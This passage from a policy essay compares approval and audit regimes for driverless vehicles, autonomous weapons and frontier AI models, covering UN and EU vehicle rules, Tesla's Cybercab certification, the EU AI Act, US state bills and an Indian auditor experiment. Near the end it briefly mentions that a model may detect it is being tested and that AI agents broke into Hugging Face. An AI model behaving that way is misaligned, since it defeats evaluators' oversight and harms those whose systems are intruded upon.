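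Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer would achieve little if the others continued, and would let less careful developers set the pace. Jared Kaplan, whom the company had put in charge of the policy in 2024, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so a promise tied to thresholds was hard to apply.

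Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but worrying. He warned that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment that raises an alarm. Another objection is that the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to wait when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to skip safety work. The old promise covered that situation, though it might have been unwise.

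Barkett and colleagues propose testing whether revisions respond to safety discoveries or to competitors. The evidence here is mixed. Anthropic cited competition and loosened its rule on pausing, which suggests drift. But it had also learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, and it required more disclosure.

Other laboratories' policies allow similar flexibility. In December 2025 METR compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies, including Anthropic's old one. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

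In August 2026, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training, six months after dropping its written commitment to pause. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 that year, though no outside authority forced it to. Written promises did not determine either decision. Both decisions show that leaders sometimes choose caution, but they provide little evidence about whether a gate would stop leaders who wanted to proceed, because the public accounts don't reveal whether any executive wanted to release GPT-6.1 and was overruled.

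A company needs a way to change its rules, since early thresholds are often wrong, but it can make them hard to change for the wrong reasons, such as pressure to launch. The delivery company could publish every proposed change with the assessor's comments, wait 90 days before a looser rule takes effect, and keep applying the old rule to any version already under review.

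## Making milestones mandatory through law and outside audit

A waiting period slows a company that wants to loosen its own release rules, but the company can also repeal the waiting period. Only a government can make a milestone compulsory for companies that would rather skip it. Governments have done this for some driverless vehicles and some weapons, but hardly at all for AI models.

The table compares nine sets of rules. The entry for California's SB 813 describes the bill as introduced in 2025.

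| Rules | Approval needed before deployment? | Who reviews? | Who pays? | Who can stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, in countries that apply it | Yes | National approval authority or its technical service | Usually the manufacturer | The authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
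| EU type approval for driverless vehicles | Yes | National approval authority or its technical service | Usually the manufacturer | The authority |
| US federal vehicle standards | No | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if it has doubts | The manufacturer; taxpayers fund NHTSA | NHTSA, but only afterwards |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for the weapons it covers | Senior defence officials | The department | The same officials, unless a superior waives the review |
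| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | No | The developer, then the European Commission | The developer | The Commission, usually afterwards |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Not the auditor |
| California SB 813 | No | A private certifier, if the developer applies | Presumably the developer | Nobody |
| White House accord | No | An external auditor | The company | The company |

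None of the rules for AI models requires an official to approve a release. Companies also pay for most of the reviews they undergo.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted one set of rules for automated driving in two votes, because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide, explains that countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law and can apply it through self-certification or official approval.

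Neither text binds a country that has not applied it. Regulation 185 is not yet in force anywhere. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, and any member can still opt out. A country that votes for a global technical regulation has to put it through its own rule-making process, but may then decide not to adopt it.

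GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a database of UN vehicle rules, summarises the manufacturer's main duties. These include the audited safety management system and in-service monitoring that UN News described. The manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

The rules also require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. This requirement could have exposed the flaw in the delivery company's simulator, where cyclists never get off and push their bicycles, because an engineer would have had to explain why its results should count as evidence about a street where people do.

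The UN rules contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance measure.

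There is good reason not to rely on fixed tests alone, because engineers can tune a vehicle to pass a known test and no list of tests covers everything that happens on a city street. But without a common limit, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. Since members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer might shop for an assessor among governments, getting approval from the more lenient authority and then selling its vehicles in the stricter country.

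Countries are still working out how to apply Regulation 185. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom listed requirements that have no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that don't correspond to any requirement. Where instructions are missing, assessors have to devise their own methods, which may differ between countries. Official guidance could resolve some of these problems, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect.

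The dispute over learned systems is harder to resolve. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider vehicles in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering, because investigators may be unable to determine why such a model caused an accident. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training and changes, partly to avoid re-approving each updated model. That would save a lot of time, but it relies on staff following the procedures, which the delivery company's engineers did not always do.

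### Type approval in the European Union

The EU already requires approval before a driverless vehicle goes on sale. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get approval for specific uses under a scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, lifts that limit only for automated valet parking. The delivery company could still register its 100 vehicles, but not 2,000 of the same type in a year.

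Valet parking was an easy place to start because the vehicle moves slowly in a confined area. The new rules cap its speed at 30 kilometres an hour. They are also much more specific than the UN text. The vehicle must avoid every collision with people or objects in its direction of travel. In one test, staff place an object in its path in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and on a ramp, and the vehicle must stop each time. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios.

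The manufacturer still has some influence over these tests. It specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the tests use an object of that size. If the system cannot detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer could specify something larger. A competent authority would refuse this only if it noticed the problem.

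The amendment also covers systems built by several firms. The manufacturer must ensure, through contracts or other arrangements, that its suppliers and service providers meet most of the same safety management requirements. At the delivery company, this would apply to the supplier that might change a camera without notice.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates vehicles that appear not to. No federal official has to approve a driverless vehicle before it carries passengers, although some states require permits.

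On 3 September 2026, Tesla began charging for rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the vehicles met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day to find out how Tesla had reached that conclusion and whether it had decided that some standards did not apply.

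A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath. The most awkward example in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) concerns the federal brake standard, which requires a foot control to activate the brakes. The Cybercab doesn't have one. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified the vehicle with temporary controls, since it is illegal for a manufacturer to disable required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and marked its entire answer as confidential.

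UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the public could read only a 30-page guide for emergency services. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether Tesla must release more. At that point the agency had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard.

Meanwhile, Tesla kept expanding. On 13 November it invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants To Sell You A Cybercab* (2026) noted three days later that the audit was still unresolved. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 773 Cybercabs on the Texas register on 17 November, after Tesla added 200 in one day. Public rides in Dallas began the same week. Every added vehicle increases what Tesla and its customers would lose from a negative finding, which will make it harder for NHTSA to issue one.

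Before the launch, Koopman had suggested that Tesla could adopt a "creative interpretation" of the standards and put large numbers of vehicles on the road while regulators spent years resolving the matter, according to The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*. Former NHTSA officials said in the same article that the dispute could end up in court, where the agency has sometimes lost.

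Tesla could instead have asked NHTSA for an exemption, which is available for vehicles that do not meet the standards but covers only 2,500 vehicles a year. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Elon Musk's plans depend on producing Cybercabs by the millions, so a limited exemption is of little use to him. Amazon's Zoox, whose driverless taxi also lacks driving controls, first certified its own vehicle, withdrew the claim after an investigation, and received an exemption in July 2026. Perversely, a manufacturer that admits its vehicle fails the standards faces a federal review and a cap, while one that claims to meet them can start driving at once.

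The Cybercab audit concerns standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and no federal standard tests how well the software drives. Tesla has claimed that its software is up to ten times safer than human drivers, while several former employees told Reuters that it still struggled with basic manoeuvres. NHTSA could uphold Tesla's certification without deciding whether the software is safe, or reject it because the car lacks a pedal that a driverless car does not need. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will drive, but the old standard applies until the change is final.

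After deployment, NHTSA can demand crash reports and make manufacturers recall vehicles with dangerous defects. State regulators can act faster. In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its vehicles had entered active construction zones. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway service in all its US markets and filed two recalls. One state regulator with stop authority thus affected a national fleet, but only after the incidents had occurred.

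For now, US companies will not need to submit a safety case to the federal government. NHTSA plans to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and lists safety cases and safety management systems among the possible topics. It is taking comments until July 2027.

### Senior reviews of autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department has a stricter rule for its own weapons than the federal government has for driverless taxis. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

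The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon performs as expected in realistic tests, and that it will stop or prompt its operators for guidance if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area they intended. Department lawyers review the weapon separately.

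As with the delivery company's milestones, one decision comes early, while the design can still change, and a later one is based on test results. The officials come from different parts of the department, so no single programme manager controls them. But they all work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and outside assessors have no formal role.

The directive also has large exceptions. It exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, because an operator could not approve each shot in time. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Pressure to deploy is greatest when the need is urgent, so this waiver could matter more than the rest of the procedure. The department does not routinely publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the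 officials refuse.

The 2023 version was still in use in February 2026, when OpenAI's agreement with the department cited it by date. Because it is department policy, not statute, the secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress but must notify the defence committees. In January 2026 the department's AI strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute when they slow AI projects. It is unclear whether the board can waive the senior reviews.

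### Binding and voluntary rules for frontier AI

The EU AI Act places the most demanding binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, assess and reduce severe risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

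The developer does not have to wait for permission to release a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice also agreed to send the Commission a report on each new model around the time they release it, which gives the Commission earlier notice.

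The Act does require a formal check before deployment for some other AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most developers of these systems will assess their own products, and the EU has postponed the requirement until December 2027 or later. Once it takes effect, software that screens job applicants will face a more formal check before release than a model that can find unknown flaws in computer networks.

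In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must include a summary of their risk assessments. Outsiders can examine the report, but nobody has to approve it.

Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. These audits aren't tied to releases, so a developer could release several models between them. An audit can still change behaviour if managers expect the auditor to read their release records later. It would be most useful if the auditor checked past decisions, for example by comparing the tests a company planned with those it ran.

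Two Californian bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify a developer's safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer could use it as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. This would give developers an incentive to accept outside review, but also to choose the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 addresses part of this risk. Its 2025 version would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would open them to public complaints about misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would require a developer to get an audit before release.

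The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that breaks the accord risks bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, though future presidents may not care about it.

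Probably none of these rules would apply to the delivery company's software-repair agent if the company built it on another developer's model. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models would fall mainly on the model's supplier, which might not know that the agent can delete customer data.

### What happens when auditors do not depend on the company

Companies choose and pay most of the auditors described above. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Starting in the 1990s, Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit but let each plant hire and pay its own auditor.

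Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment on this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
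- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They recorded only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. In response, plants cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

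Because the plants were randomly assigned, this is far stronger evidence than the accident investigations behind most claims about independence. It supports Koopman's view that outcomes follow incentives, since auditors in the same state and industry became more truthful once their incentives changed. It also suggests that making audits compulsory is not enough. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for over a decade, and most of the plants that broke the particulate limit had passed them.

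The comparison with autonomous systems has limits. The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much central payment or random assignment would achieve alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered just as much, because they let the researchers catch false reports. Nobody can check a safety case with a similar direct measurement. Honest assessors may disagree about whether a detector is good enough for a street with a school, so a central payer could struggle to tell poor work from a reasonable difference of opinion. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that polluted too much, whereas an auditor's report on an AI model may have no consequences.

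Assigning auditors at random also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only three firms can assess a frontier model, and two of them do other business with its developer, only one is left to assign. Random assignment is better suited to driverless vehicles, because testing companies already assess cars in many countries.

Some of the design could still be used. Developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would appoint the assessor from a list of qualified firms. A second assessor could repeat a tenth of the tests, chosen without notice. At the delivery company, this might mean rerunning 6 of the 60 trials with the child-sized dummy. The repeat would make it riskier for the first assessor to invent results, though it would do little to show whether 60 trials were enough.

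### The case against compulsory approval

The most serious objection to requiring approval is that it delays benefits. This objection applies General Motors' argument for speed to regulators. Officials may give too little weight to the people an earlier launch would have saved, because nobody can identify them.

The strength of this objection depends on how many unsafe systems developers submit for approval and how many of those the approval process catches. Suppose human drivers cause 2 injury collisions per million miles in the same service, safe driverless vehicles cause 1, and unsafe ones cause 7.5. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving 80 miles a day covers 0.73 million miles in three months and 2.92 million in a year. Suppose also that approval takes three months and catches half of the unsafe fleets. Without the approval requirement, an unsafe fleet would drive for a year before anyone withdrew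 it.

- Delaying a safe fleet causes 0.73 × (2 − 1) = 0.73 extra injury collisions.
- Reviewing an unsafe fleet prevents 0.5 × 2.92 × (7.5 − 2) ≈ 8 on average.

Approval then prevents more injuries than it causes if the share of unsafe fleets is above:

0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 8) ≈ 8%

If the approval process is so superficial that it catches only a tenth of unsafe fleets, the threshold rises to about 31%. These figures are invented, but they show that a weak approval process can do more harm than none, because it causes the same delay as a stronger one and gives less protection.

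Regulators can shorten the delay by reviewing evidence during development and approving a small fleet first. They can also approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices with AI submit a plan for how they will modify a device and check each modification. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. The delivery company could get similar advance approval to retrain its detector within stated limits.

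Pressing regulators to act quickly is also risky. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) studied American drug approvals after Congress had set deadlines for reviewing them. Drugs that officials approved just before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the association cannot prove that officials rushed. Even so, a government that sets a deadline without hiring enough reviewers can create the same pressure as at the delivery company.

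Regulators are short of expertise because they compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Placing the burden of proof on the developer helps up to a point, because a reviewer can then refuse an argument she cannot follow without needing to know as much as the engineers. But if she understands too little, she will refuse good arguments along with bad ones, and the industry will press her superiors to stop refusing anything. The shortage also makes delegation tempting, as it did with Boeing.

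Sharing work between countries could help. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have suggested that authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle that uses it, as they already do for tyres and lights. One group of specialists could then examine a system that ten manufacturers buy, and small manufacturers would avoid paying for the same assessment again. The proposal also notes that a supplier might withhold information from the manufacturer, and that each might claim the other was legally responsible.

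Critics also expect compulsory approval to turn into box-ticking, in which companies write what officials want to read. This happened with the Nimrod's safety case and Gujarat's old audits. The risk is a strong reason to give officials something other than documents to examine, though it isn't decisive against compulsory approval, because companies can tick boxes in a voluntary system too. The EU's valet-parking rules address it by having the authority set pass criteria and order extra tests. Monitoring in service also helps, since a company that promised two stranded vehicles per 10,000 miles and had eight would have to explain the difference.

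Finally, the cost of approval can protect large firms from smaller competitors. If approval costs €1 million, a company with 10,000 vehicles pays €100 per vehicle and one with 100 pays €10,000. Rules can narrow this gap by requiring less evidence for smaller risks, such as five slow vehicles in daylight, and by exempting developers of weaker AI models, as the AI Act's training threshold mostly does. Any relaxation should depend on the harm the system could do, not on the company's revenue, because a start-up with five vehicles can still kill a cyclist.

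These objections are weaker against vehicle approval than against frontier model approval. Vehicle authorities have test tracks, accident statistics, experienced testers and human drivers for comparison. An official reviewing a frontier model has few settled tests, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The possible harm is also greater, so the lack of good tests is a weak reason for leaving the decision to the developer.

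A compulsory waiting period would be an intermediate step. American companies planning a large merger already have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can demand more information and extend the wait. An AI developer could similarly file its safety case and release the model after the wait unless the regulator objected. This would be weaker protection than NASA or the Navy has, because the release would not need the regulator's approval, but the regulator would see the evidence while it could still act. The rule would also have to cover internal use, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.
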